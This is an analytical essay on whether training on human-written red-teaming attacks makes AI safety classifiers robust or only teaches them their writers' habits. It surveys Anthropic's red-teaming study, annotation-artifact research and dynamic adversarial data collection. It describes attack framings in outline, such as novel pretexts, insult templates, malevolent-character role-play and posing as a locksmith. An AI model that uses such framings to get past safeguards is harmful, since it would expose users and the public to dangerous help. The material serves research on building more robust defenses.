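# Does Human-Written Adversarial Data Teach Models Robustness or the Habits of Its Writers?

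## How people write attacks for training data, and what is in dispute

Adversarial data are examples that people write on purpose to make an AI model err. In AI safety, most are prompts, such as a request for help with a burglary disguised as a scene from a novel. Developers pay people to write these prompts and then train models on them, hoping to make the models robust, which means that they behave correctly on attacks and ordinary requests that differ from the training data. A writer is anyone who composes an example, and a red-teamer is a writer who attacks an AI system. The term "red-teamer" comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy.

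The dispute is over whether a model trained on this material learns to recognise harmful intent in any wording, or learns the phrases, topics and templates of the people the developer hired. In the second case, an attacker who writes differently should have a fair chance of succeeding.

Collection usually runs in a cycle. A developer gives the writers instructions, which may define harm or only suggest some topics. Each writer tries prompts on a live model (which researchers call the "model in the loop"), reads the answers and adjusts the next attempt. The developer pays for finished work or, in some schemes, for successful attacks. Raters, who label examples but don't write them, check whether each attack drew out something harmful. The developer may then use the attacks to train a safety classifier, a separate model that decides whether a prompt or reply is harmful, or to train the assistant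 itself to answer them better. The next round begins when writers attack the retrained model.

### Anthropic's red-teaming study of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one such collection in unusual detail. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on chat assistants built by the AI company Anthropic. The models are long obsolete, but the company published the procedure and conversations, so outsiders can still see what the writers did.

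Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reprint the instructions. Anthropic asked the workers to make the AI "behave badly", and to prefer open questions on sensitive subjects to attempts at extracting swear words. Four sample topics followed, with a plea to make up others: the AI's opinion of people from different cultures, a general chat that drifts into inappropriate remarks, help with a crime such as robbing a bank, and indirect manipulation, such as asking the AI to talk like an extremist. (Such wording can itself change how often attacks succeed, as Feffer and colleagues found in simulations.)

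A writer began by describing the planned attack in a line or two, then talked to the assistant for about four turns. At each turn the writer saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. This gave the writer two chances per turn to get a harmful answer, and gave Anthropic a labelled pair of answers. At the end the writer rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each paid task consisted of five conversations.

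Most of the training data came from 17,739 attacks on one model, which had 52 billion parameters and was protected only by a prompt full of examples of good conduct. Anthropic used the writers' choices between the model's answers to train a preference model, which scores any answer for harmlessness. The company used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the assistant drafted sixteen answers and showed only the two that scored best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training adjusted the assistant itself until its answers scored well.

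The assistants trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, as measured by the preference model's scores. But they had been trained to maximise those scores, and the writers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. The writers also came from the same pool of workers whose choices had trained the preference model, so the study gives little evidence of how the assistants would have fared against people outside that pool.

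Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 people wrote some 80% of the attacks, which works out to an average of more than 600 each. The other writers averaged about 30. The favorite topics and style of each of those 50 people therefore went into the data hundreds of times.

Some workers just filled in the blanks of a template, such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". With twenty groups of people and twenty-six letters, that template yields 520 nearly identical attacks. Ganguli and colleagues call such data low-quality and attribute this to the pay. Of the 324 workers, 307 came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where Anthropic paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. A worker who completed two sets an hour earned at least $15, the Californian minimum wage at the time, and one who completed four earned twice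 as much. Workers paid by the set earn more per hour by working faster, and the quickest way to do that is to reuse an attack instead of thinking of a new one.

Other pay schemes create different incentives. The remaining 17 workers, from the freelancing site Upwork, earned $20 an hour, so they had no financial reason to rush, but also none to vary their attacks. Paying for each successful attack would arguably reduce variety further, since a writer who found one that worked would earn the most by repeating it. Anthropic's released data includes an anonymous number for each writer and the site the writer came from, so anyone can look for these patterns. Ganguli and colleagues describe the template attacks but do not count them. Their statistical check on prolific workers confirms that these workers did not distort the comparison between models, but it did not cover whether the models picked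 up the workers' habits.

The attacks the crowd left out may matter as much as the ones it repeated. No worker asked for a malicious program, although the models had trained partly on computer code. Anthropic's own staff, attacking informally, found that they could get harmful answers from an assistant trained with reinforcement learning by asking it to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack that does not appear in the released data. This is an anecdote with no reported success rate, but it is roughly what one would expect if the model were protected only against the kinds of attack the crowd had thought of.

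### Habits of writing and slants of labelling

Anthropic also had three raters review each of 1,000 of the conversations, and they often disagreed about whether the attack had worked. Agreement among the raters and the original writer was 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised the figure to 0.49.

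Both this sort of disagreement and the template-filling are often called annotator bias, which causes some confusion in the literature. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies the disagreement. In one of its examples, five people were asked which of two sentences was funnier. Two chose the first, one chose the second and two called it a tie. In hate speech, the differences can follow a reader's background, because a phrase that seems innocuous to one group may offend another. When Deng and colleagues gave a model a learned profile of each rater, the model predicted labels better on six of eight datasets, so these slants are consistent enough for a model to learn.

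The dispute over adversarial data concerns how attacks are written rather than how they are labeled. A habit here means a phrase, topic, template or style that one writer or a small group uses more often than people in general. Habits and slanted labels need different remedies. To address slanted labels, a developer can collect more labels for each text or model the disagreement among raters, as Deng and colleagues do. Neither step removes an overused template, since every additional rater reads the same template and may correctly label it an attack. Anthropic's procedure mixed the two problems, because the person who wrote the attack also chose the more harmful answer.

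### How such data are made now

Red-teaming has since become largely automated. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 pieces of work, of which 190 use AI systems to write the attacks and 38 use people. Many of these exercises only test a model, though their prompts can end up in training sets later. Most of the human exercises that the review sorts by headcount still had fewer than 100 attackers. Pay now ranges from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of a security professional's time, and competitions offer prizes.

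For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people about how they build these datasets. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. The interviewees make data in three ways. Some rework an older dataset. Others start from scratch. One of these combined prompts from people, which he found more nuanced, with prompts from a language model, which covered more topics. Four gathered exchanges between people and chatbots, for instance by running contests in which participants tried to break a model under set conditions.

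People who sample from existing attack datasets can inherit their repetition, along with the original writers' idea of what counts as harm. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had worked with BeaverTails, a widely used collection of harmful questions, and said that most of its sentences restate the same harmful actions. Another said that many prompts in AdvBench, a standard set for testing attacks, differ only on the surface. These are users' impressions, and the study did not measure the overlap. Repetition also doesn't prove a human habit, because language models produce many near-duplicates too.

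Checking has become harder too. Eight of the 22 used some human evaluation, mostly alongside automatic judges. The organiser of one contest had more than two million chats and could not have hired enough people to read them. Another interviewee, who had recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, suspected that anonymous workers rush to collect their credits. Anthropic had made much the same complaint about its writers.

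Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to published datasets than to what large developers do in private. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) partly fills that gap with 17 interviews in China, many of them with people at technology companies. An outside expert testing a government chatbot wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list, so the vocabulary of the attacks was set in advance. A red-teamer at another firm collected false news stories from the web and had ChatGPT rewrite each into many variants, a method his whole team then adopted. This rewriting varies the wording but presumably adds no new underlying stories.

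### Two language tasks and three claims

Safety datasets are seldom suited to clean experiments, and much of the best controlled evidence comes from two older tests of language understanding. In one of these, natural language inference, a model reads a premise, such as "a man is playing a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis. It then decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or does neither. A crowdworker usually receives the premise and writes one hypothesis for each of the three answers.

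In reading comprehension, a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. Crowdworkers write the questions. In adversarial versions of the task, they keep trying questions on a model until it gets one wrong that a person could still answer correctly.

There is reason to expect these results to carry over to safety training. The workers come from the same marketplaces, know the intended label as they write, and can save effort by reusing a formula that has worked. But the two settings also differ in ways that could make the problem worse or milder. In inference data, the same person normally writes examples for every answer, so that person's style alone reveals little about the label. Anthropic's red-teamers wrote only attacks. If a developer takes its harmless examples from another source, any mannerism of the red-teamers becomes a sign of harm, and the problem could be worse than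 in the language tasks. On the other hand, a modern assistant has been trained on far more text than the small models in many of the older experiments, and safety data are only one part of its training, so a few people's quirks may matter less. People also agree more readily on whether one sentence follows from another than on whether a reply is harmful.

The case against human-written adversarial data comes down to three claims, and each could be true while the next is false.

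The weakest claim is that the data contains its writers' habits. Anthropic's templates show this for one dataset, but not how much of the dataset is templated. A more general test is whether a model can identify who wrote an example from the text alone.

A stronger claim is that models use these habits. For that to happen, a habit must become an annotation artifact, a feature that predicts the label because of how people made the data and not because of the task. The model can then learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the dataset but fails elsewhere, such as treating any question about insulting terms as an attack. Experimenters can test for this by rewording a prompt without changing its intent, or by making the intent harmless while keeping the wording.

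The claim that matters most to developers is that protection fails when the writers change. A writer-disjoint test, in which every test example comes from people who wrote none of the training data, checks this directly. A drop in performance on such a test is some evidence for the claim, but the new writers may simply have written harder attacks. A fair comparison therefore also needs new attacks of similar difficulty from the original writers.

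## The view that models learn their writers

The case against human-written attacks is based on how training works. Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels, and the model can use any cue that predicts them. If one writer's favorite phrase predicts the label "attack" about as well as the intent behind the prompt does, nothing in the training favors the intent, and the phrase is much easier to learn. On this view, a developer who hires a few dozen people to attack a model ends up with a model that is good at recognizing how those people write.

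### Guessing the answer from half the question

The best-known evidence comes from natural language inference, where judging a hypothesis without its premise should be impossible. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighboring words. It gave the right answer for 67% of SNLI, a dataset whose hypotheses crowdworkers wrote in response to photo captions. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, which draws its premises from more varied sources, the classifier scored about 53%, against 35% for guessing.

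The workers had left clues to the labels in their wording. When they needed a false sentence, they often negated something, so "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. When they needed a sentence that might be true, they often added a purpose. Given a description of a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was selling them to help provide for her family. True sentences tended to be short and vague, with "animal" in place of "dog". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick".

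Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and their model beat the most-common-answer baseline on six. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets in which people had written the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets where people had only labeled the pairs, the model did not beat the baseline. This fits the idea that writing is the main source of the clues. It isn't the only source, though, since the model scored 87% on one automatically generated dataset, against a baseline of 65%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses the test, with ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model.

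These experiments show that the clues exist, but a model that sees both sentences might ignore them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. They then tested three leading models of the time that read both sentences. The best scored 93% on the easy SNLI questions and 73% on the hard ones, and the other two showed similar gaps. So shortcuts raised the models' overall scores considerably. But 73% is far above chance, even though the obvious clues pointed to the wrong answer on these questions, so the models had also learned something about inference.

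### When a habit becomes a shortcut

A writer's habit of using a phrase is harmless by itself. It can become a shortcut for the model when the share of attacks among prompts containing the phrase, P(attack | phrase), differs from the share among all prompts, P(attack).

Suppose a developer has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. One writer wrote 300 of the attacks and used the same stock phrase, such as "this is for a novel I'm writing", in 80% of them. Everyone else uses the phrase in 1% of their prompts, in attacks and harmless prompts alike.

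| Prompts | Number | Containing the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by the prolific writer | 300 | 240 |
| Attacks by everyone else | 700 | 7 |
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 | 10 |

The phrase appears in 247 attacks and 10 harmless prompts, so 96% of the prompts containing it are attacks, compared with 50% of prompts overall. A model that only flagged the phrase would catch about a quarter of the attacks. It would do equally well on new prompts from the same people, and the developer might conclude that it had learned something about harm. But it would catch only 1% of a new writer's attacks, the same as the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake.

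Real datasets contain thousands of words and phrases, and some will line up with a label by chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test to find those that do so too often for chance to explain:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

Here n is the number of examples containing the phrase, p is the share of them with a given label, and p0 is the share expected if the phrase were uninformative. In the example, p is 0.961, p0 is 0.5 and n is 257, which gives a z of about 15. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to some 28,000 words in SNLI. They set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5, to allow for so many comparisons, and a very large number of words exceeded it.

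Collecting more data from the same people doesn't help. Gardner and colleagues show this with a model in which people discard some of the examples that don't fit their expectations. Suppose "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative film reviews, but the people collecting them throw out half the negative ones that contain it. Two-thirds of the remaining reviews with "amazing" will then be positive, however many they collect. Similarly, ten times as many prompts from the same writers would leave the stock phrase at 96% and raise its z to about 47.

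Hiring more writers, which Mor Geva and colleagues suggested in 2019, works better but takes many of them. If ten people each write 100 of the attacks, and each has a different stock phrase, 90% of the examples containing any one of those phrases are still attacks. A model that learned all ten phrases would catch 82% of the attacks in the dataset but only 10% of a new writer's. If a hundred people write ten attacks each, the share for each phrase falls to 64% and its z-score to about 1.5, which is hard to tell from chance.

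Adding more writers only works if their habits are unrelated, as Gardner and colleagues point out. Instructions that everyone reads can push all the writers in the same direction, as the example of puppies running to catch a stick apparently did in SNLI. Anthropic's red-teamers all read the same four sample topics, so a larger crowd might have produced many more attacks on those topics.

Models also pick up much weaker signals than the stock phrase. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as its only input. For each of the three answers, they compared the 50 words with the highest z for that answer and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the answer a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher when it saw the high-scoring words. These included ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near", which a person looking for suspicious phrases would pass over. One-word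 inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

### Correlations that ought to be there

One objection is that many words predict a label for good reason. A request that mentions nerve agents is probably more likely to be an attack than one that mentions gardening, whoever wrote it. The z test would flag "nerve agent" along with the stock phrase, but a safety classifier that ignored it would lose useful information.

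Gardner and colleagues argue that in complex language tasks, no single word should predict the answer, because meaning depends on how words combine. Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that almost every feature of a text correlates with the label to some degree, so people need knowledge of the subject to pick out the correlations that threaten robustness. Gardner and colleagues themselves allow for exceptions, such as a strong correlation they found in a test of English grammar that reflected how the word "of" works. Gururangan and colleagues make a similar point about the word "animal", since dogs are animals and a model should learn that.

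Defenders of this view reply by asking where a correlation comes from and whether it would survive a change of writers. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of the field, a spurious correlation requires a background factor that is informative about both the text and the label in the training data. One of its examples is the link between negation and contradiction, which appears in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. In the stock-phrase example, the background factor is the writer, who explains both the phrase and the label.

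A developer who knows who wrote each prompt can check this. Without the prolific writer's 300 attacks, the example has 700 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, so 41% of the prompts are attacks. The phrase appears in 7 attacks and 10 harmless prompts, which is also 41%, so it no longer helps predict whether a prompt is an attack. "Nerve agent" presumably still would. The objection therefore limits what a high z can prove, but the stock phrase's link to attacks still came from one writer.

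### Why red-teamers are easier to learn

Having each person write examples for every label, as SNLI's workers did, would keep the stock phrase from predicting the label. If the prolific writer had also written 300 of the harmless prompts and used the phrase in 80% of them, it would appear in 247 prompts of each kind.

Red-teamers often write only attacks, so a model can label their text correctly just by recognizing the writer. Unusual punctuation, long set-ups and favorite subjects all help identify a writer, even without a stock phrase. In Anthropic's data, recognizing the 50 or so most prolific writers would be enough to catch most of the attacks.

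The risk that a model learns its writers' habits depends on what the developer trains. A safety classifier that learns to separate red-teamers' prompts from ordinary users' prompts is fully exposed to this risk. The preference model that Anthropic trained on its red-teaming data is less exposed because it compared two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt writer's style alone could not indicate which answer was worse.

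### Hate speech from a handful of accounts

The closest real case comes from hate-speech detection. In 2016, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published one of the most popular datasets in the field, which contains about 16,000 tweets labeled as sexist, racist or neither. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete traced the 14,949 tweets still online to their accounts and found that two accounts had written 65% of the hateful ones. A single account had written more than 90% of the racist tweets.

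Arango and colleagues calculated how well a program could do if it recognized those two accounts and nothing else. It would label one account's tweets as sexist, the other's as racist and all the rest as harmless. This would earn an F1 score of 87 out of 100. (F1 is high only if a system finds most of a category and rarely flags anything else by mistake.)

They then re-ran two of the best-scoring detectors, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and the other by Agrawal and Awekar. In both original tests, information from the test tweets had leaked into the training. Arango and colleagues first fixed these leaks, then separated the users so that nobody had tweets in both the training and test data. The scores below are averages over the categories.

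| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues' detector | Agrawal and Awekar's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leaks fixed, same users in training and test | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Users separated | 43.9 | 34.9 |

The effect of the writers is the drop between the last two rows, about 29 points for one detector and 45 for the other. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the final test merged sexist and racist tweets into one category, and two of its three versions had a much higher share of hateful tweets. But the detectors also caught a far smaller percentage of the hateful tweets, a measure that depends less on how many tweets are hateful. They caught between 48% and 81% with the same users in both sets, depending on the detector and the kind of hate, and 15% and 3.5% with new users.

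Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, provide a cleaner comparison because they kept the categories the same. Almost all the racist tweets had disappeared by then, so they tested for sexism only. Separating the users between training and test data lowered the score from 80.3 to 61.1. In a second Twitter dataset, where 566 accounts had written the 1,118 hateful tweets, an average of two each, the same change lowered the score only from 69.9 to 68.8. With a mixture of the two datasets and a limit on the number of tweets per user, the drop was between the other two, from 82.0 to 75.7. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that the drop comes from a few people writing most of the examples, and that models perform well on new writers when the training data comes from enough different people.

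Part of the drop may come from subject matter. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, note that most of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data concern an Australian television show, and most of the racist ones are anti-Muslim. A detector that had learned the show's vocabulary would fail on new users who wrote about something else, even if it had learned no one's style. The developer would see much the same failure, but the remedy would be to collect attacks on more topics.

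Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the data. They limited each user to 250 tweets per category, added hateful tweets from the second dataset, and tested the detectors on a third dataset. The F1 score for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 for one detector and 62 for the other, with half as much training data. But the repaired data also contained a higher proportion of hateful tweets, and the detectors wrongly flagged far more harmless tweets as well as catching far more hateful ones. The average over both categories rose by only four to seven points, so the repair helped less than the scores for hateful tweets alone suggest.

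It is hard to know how common such concentration is. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) examined 63 datasets of abusive language in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, and only four fully described who had written the content. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found that scores on popular datasets fall sharply under more realistic conditions, especially where more of the abuse is implicit. This is a concern for red-teaming data because many attacks are written to hide their intent.

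### Finding the author inside the detector

Low scores on new users don't show what a detector has learned. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, to detect hate speech, and then tested whether a simple classifier could identify a text's author from BERT's internal representation of it. On tweets by the ten most prolific authors in the Waseem and Hovy data, the classifier was right 88% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most frequent author.

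However, most of that ability was there before any training on hate speech, when BERT's representations allowed 84% accuracy. After the training, the classifier identified the authors of Reddit comments, where no author dominated, 40% of the time among 25 candidates and 22% of the time among 50. Both figures are well above chance but slightly lower than before the training. So the training strengthened the traces of authorship only in the dataset where a few people had written most of the hate speech.

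A trace of the author also doesn't prove that the detector relies on it. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that authorship accounted for 61% of the variation in the detector's predictions on Twitter, against 22% on Reddit. But some of those Twitter users posted far more hate than others, so even a perfect detector's predictions would vary by author. Stronger evidence is that the detector wrongly flagged harmless posts much more often for some authors than for others. These error rates are rough, since the tenth author had only 25 tweets and the test used about a fifth of the data.

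Recognizing an author can be useful on social media, because people who post hate tend to post it again. Chaudhry and Lease gave their detector each author's recent tweets, and its score on the Waseem and Hovy data rose from 80.3 to 87.6 when the same users appeared in training and test. When no user appeared in both, it rose only from 61.1 to 63.6. A platform that sees the same users every day might reasonably want the larger gain, but recognizing red-teamers doesn't help the developer who hires them, because the people who later attack the model will mostly be strangers.

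## The view that repeated attack builds robustness

Defenders of adversarial data argue that repeated attack and retraining change what a model learns. Writers attack the model, and the developer retrains it on their attacks before they try again, so any shortcut it has picked up becomes a weakness for them to exploit. The people whose tweets are in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, by contrast, weren't trying to get past a detector, and nobody retrained the detectors on posts that had got past them.

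Nie, Williams and colleagues used this method to build a large inference dataset in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). They argue that people can exploit a model's biases to fool it, which yields useful training examples "until the bias is mitigated". Wallace, Williams and colleagues add in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) that a better model pushes writers to invent new kinds of examples, so many rounds would ideally cover most of what the task requires. This argument applies only to dynamic collection, in which the developer updates the model between rounds. In static collection the model stays the same, so a trick that works once will keep working.

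### Why a habit stops paying

Nie and colleagues gave each Mechanical Turk worker a passage and a target answer, such as "definitely incorrect", and asked for a sentence that fit the answer. The worker saw the probability the model gave each answer, and kept writing sentences until the model got one wrong or the attempts ran out (five in the first round, ten later). Workers earned a bonus only if the model was wrong and other people agreed with the worker's answer.

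Suppose the developer in the stock-phrase example pays by this rule. After the first round of training, the classifier flags nearly everything that contains "this is for a novel I'm writing". The prolific writer tries the phrase again, earns nothing and drops it. The writer's next 300 attacks pose as questions from nurses, locksmiths and worried parents. A classifier that relied only on the old phrase would catch none of them, so it has to learn other cues. It might learn to recognize harmful intent, or it might learn to flag questions from locksmiths, in which case the writer would stop earning money by posing as one in the following round.

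Some evidence suggests that writers change their methods of attack over time. Nie and colleagues had an expert classify 500 of the successful examples from each round. The share that relied on numbers, for instance by making the model work out an age from two dates, fell from 38% in the first round to 32% in the second and under a fifth in the third. But the third round also used news, fiction and court transcripts, which may contain fewer dates than Wikipedia. The first two rounds both used Wikipedia, and the drop between them was only six percentage points.

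The incentive is also weaker in practice than in the argument. Nie and colleagues paid bonuses for fooling the model, as did Wallace and colleagues. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had crowdworkers write offensive messages that a classifier would miss, but awarded points that had no effect on pay. Anthropic didn't tie its red-teamers' pay to success, so they had no financial incentive to fool the model.

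Even a well-designed bonus discourages a habit only after the developer retrains the model. Until then, annotators can keep earning the bonus by repeating what works. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, saw such repetition in a four-round project on hate speech. Some of their annotators filled in templates such as "[identity] are [negative attribute]", partly to cover many groups and partly to fool the model as often as possible. The annotators earned £16 an hour however often they fooled the model, so wanting a good score was enough to encourage repetition. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates after the second round.

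Shorter rounds should help, because writers have less time to reuse a trick before the model is retrained. Wallace and colleagues collected 550 examples a round and retrained the model about once a day. The third round of Nie and colleagues' project had more than 103,000 examples.

### What retraining leaves in the data

Retraining doesn't remove the old shortcut from the data. After the second round, the developer has 1,300 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. Of the 257 prompts containing the stock phrase, 247 are still attacks. The phrase's z-score falls from about 15 to 13, but only because attacks now make up a larger share of all the prompts. The new attacks teach the model that an attack doesn't need the phrase, but a prompt with the phrase is still as likely to be an attack as before, so the model will probably go on flagging real novelists.

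The developer would need about 220 more harmless prompts containing the phrase to make it uninformative. Whether the writers supply them depends on which classifier mistakes they are rewarded for finding. Dinan and colleagues rewarded workers only for offensive messages that the classifier marked as safe. The safe messages in the training data came from a collection of friendly small talk, so nobody was looking for harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flagged. Vidgen and colleagues counted both kinds of error, so a novelist's harmless question would be a successful attack if the model flagged it.

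They also asked for such examples directly. For about half the entries in the last three rounds, annotators took an existing text and changed as little as possible to reverse its label. They might replace "black people" with "the local council" as the target of an insult, or turn an attack on Muslims into a denial that Muslims are a threat. Most of the original wording then appears under both labels, so it predicts neither. The annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers, so this part of the remedy came from the instructions rather than from attempts to fool the model.

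### Guarding against one model and one crowd

The best-known attempt to make repeated attack routine is Dynabench, an open-source website described by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues in *Dynabench* (2021). A visitor types an example and immediately sees the model's answer and its confidence. The site can also show which words influenced the answer most, so a writer can look for shortcuts the model is using. Other people check the examples, which then help to train the next model. Dynabench began at Facebook with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. It later moved to MLCommons, an engineering consortium, which reports more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples.

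A writer who faces one model for long enough may learn only that model's quirks. From the second round on, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of the language model RoBERTa from different random starting points and sent each attempt to a randomly chosen copy. But the copies shared most of their weaknesses. Before training on the third round, RoBERTa got 20% of that round's test questions right, which is worse than guessing, while BERT, an older model with nearly the same training data, got 33%. The writers had evidently found faults specific to RoBERTa. Dynabench's next inference round used two different kinds of model.

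Dinan and colleagues required each message after the first round to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. This kept workers from scoring with messages that the original caught but the latest one no longer did. Such messages were rare anyway, making up under 1% of attempts in the rounds without a conversation as context.

Changing the source material keeps writers from returning to the same subjects. Nie and colleagues used new passages in every round. Half the time, Dinan and colleagues suggested a topic from a list of 1,365, which included Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. On Dynabench, people who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than people who wrote from scratch.

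Independent checking matters more in adversarial data collection than in ordinary data collection, because a writer can also "fool" a model by giving a wrong or debatable label. In Nie and colleagues' project, the model's answer differed from the writer's on 18.5% of examples, but other people confirmed the writer's answer on only about half of these.

Testing a model on examples by people who wrote none of its training data can reveal that it has learned its training writers' habits, though it doesn't prevent this. Nie and colleagues ran such a test and judged the difference in performance small. Vidgen and colleagues, who had recruited only twenty annotators, saw performance drop substantially when they held some of them out.

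Kiela and colleagues also acknowledge that writers may concentrate on the latest weakness while the model forgets what it learned earlier. They recommend testing on every past round, as programmers keep their old software tests. With that precaution, they expect annotators to find and fix any bias "in the limit". They also advise mixing in ordinary examples, since Bartolo and colleagues had found in 2020 that a question-answering model trained only on adversarial questions did worse on normal ones. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, even Bowman, a prominent critic, calls the method promising for making training data, though "unfixably broken" for making benchmarks.

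### How far the rounds can go in theory

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines the "in the limit" claim mathematically. In its model, the developer trains a classifier on some starting data, and writers return a perfectly representative sample of everything the classifier gets wrong. The developer mixes these errors with the starting data in equal parts, trains a new classifier and repeats the process. The final system takes a majority vote of all the classifiers.

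The assumptions are generous. Some classifier available to the developer makes no errors, data are unlimited, and training always produces a classifier whose error rate on its own training mix is at most a small number, ε. The writers have no habits, because they find each kind of error in proportion to how common it is.

If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough. Each classifier would correctly classify every example its predecessors got wrong, so no two would share a mistake and the vote would never be wrong. With imperfect training, a classifier can exceed its average error rate on one part of the mix if it does better on the rest. The table assumes that the starting data match the cases the developer cares about.

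| Classifier | Training mix | Highest possible error rate on any one part |
|---|---|---|
| First | Starting data | ε |
| Second | Starting data and the first's errors, half each | 2ε |
| Third | Starting data, the first's errors and the second's errors, a third each | 3ε |

The vote goes wrong only where at least two classifiers do. The first is wrong on at most ε of all cases, and the second on at most 2ε of those, so both are wrong on at most 2ε². The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third and 6ε² for the second and third. The total is:

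error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

For a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, three rounds therefore guarantee an error rate of at most 0.11%, about a ninth of the original. The guaranteed maximum is 2.75% for a classifier that starts at 5%, and 11% for one that starts at 10%, which is no improvement. The bound grows as the starting data differ more from the cases that matter.

The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so it doesn't cover the common practice of deploying only the newest classifier. The third classifier alone could be wrong on up to 3ε of cases.

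Shirali and colleagues prove that going beyond three rounds cannot guarantee an error below ε²/8, however many rounds are run and however the data or the votes are weighted. They construct a case in which every classifier fails on the same small core of examples and also makes many new mistakes elsewhere. Because the writers report all these errors in proportion, the core is always a tiny share of the training data, and each new classifier can fail on it and still keep its error within ε. In safety training, the core might be a rare type of attack that the writers keep reporting but that common attacks always outnumber.

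This worst case still leaves room for progress. With ε at 1%, the floor is about 0.001%, far below the 0.11% that three rounds guarantee, and more favorable sequences of classifiers could go lower. To see how often the process stalls, Shirali and colleagues simulated it on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In place of human writers, the simulation gave more weight to the examples that each classifier got wrong. The error leveled off above zero on both datasets, although zero was attainable. Runs that resembled the constructed case in their early rounds tended to end with more errors. The classifiers were small, with at most 120,000 adjustable parameters, so the simulations are weak evidence of where a large language model would stall.

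Disputed labels make the problem worse. If more than a fraction ε of the examples have random labels, no classifier can learn them, and writers will keep finding "errors" there. Shirali and colleagues prove that such examples can come to make up a substantial part of the training data. This is a concern for red-teaming because Anthropic's raters often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, though real disagreement is rarely random.

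A design with nine rounds, in three groups of three, improves the guarantee to an error on the order of ε³. The developer runs three rounds, treats the resulting vote as a single classifier, collects its errors and starts the next three rounds from the new mix. The final classifier is a vote among the three groups. Shirali and colleagues doubt that anyone could manage many more layers, since the longest real experiment they knew of had twenty rounds.

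The theory assumes perfect writers, and this assumption matters most for the question of writer habits. It strengthens the negative results, because real writers will presumably do no better. But it weakens the positive results, because real writers return only the errors they think of, and the theory can't show that retraining on those errors will protect a model against anyone else.

### What the view predicts

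If repeated attack builds robustness, knowing who wrote an example should help a model less with each round, even if the model can still tell writers apart. Its scores on new writers should also approach its scores on familiar ones. Safety classifiers trained over several rounds should respond to what a prompt asks for and tolerate alarming words in harmless requests, at least where writers also got credit for harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly flagged. A classifier trained only on attacks could become harder to fool but still flag harmless requests, such as a novelist's.

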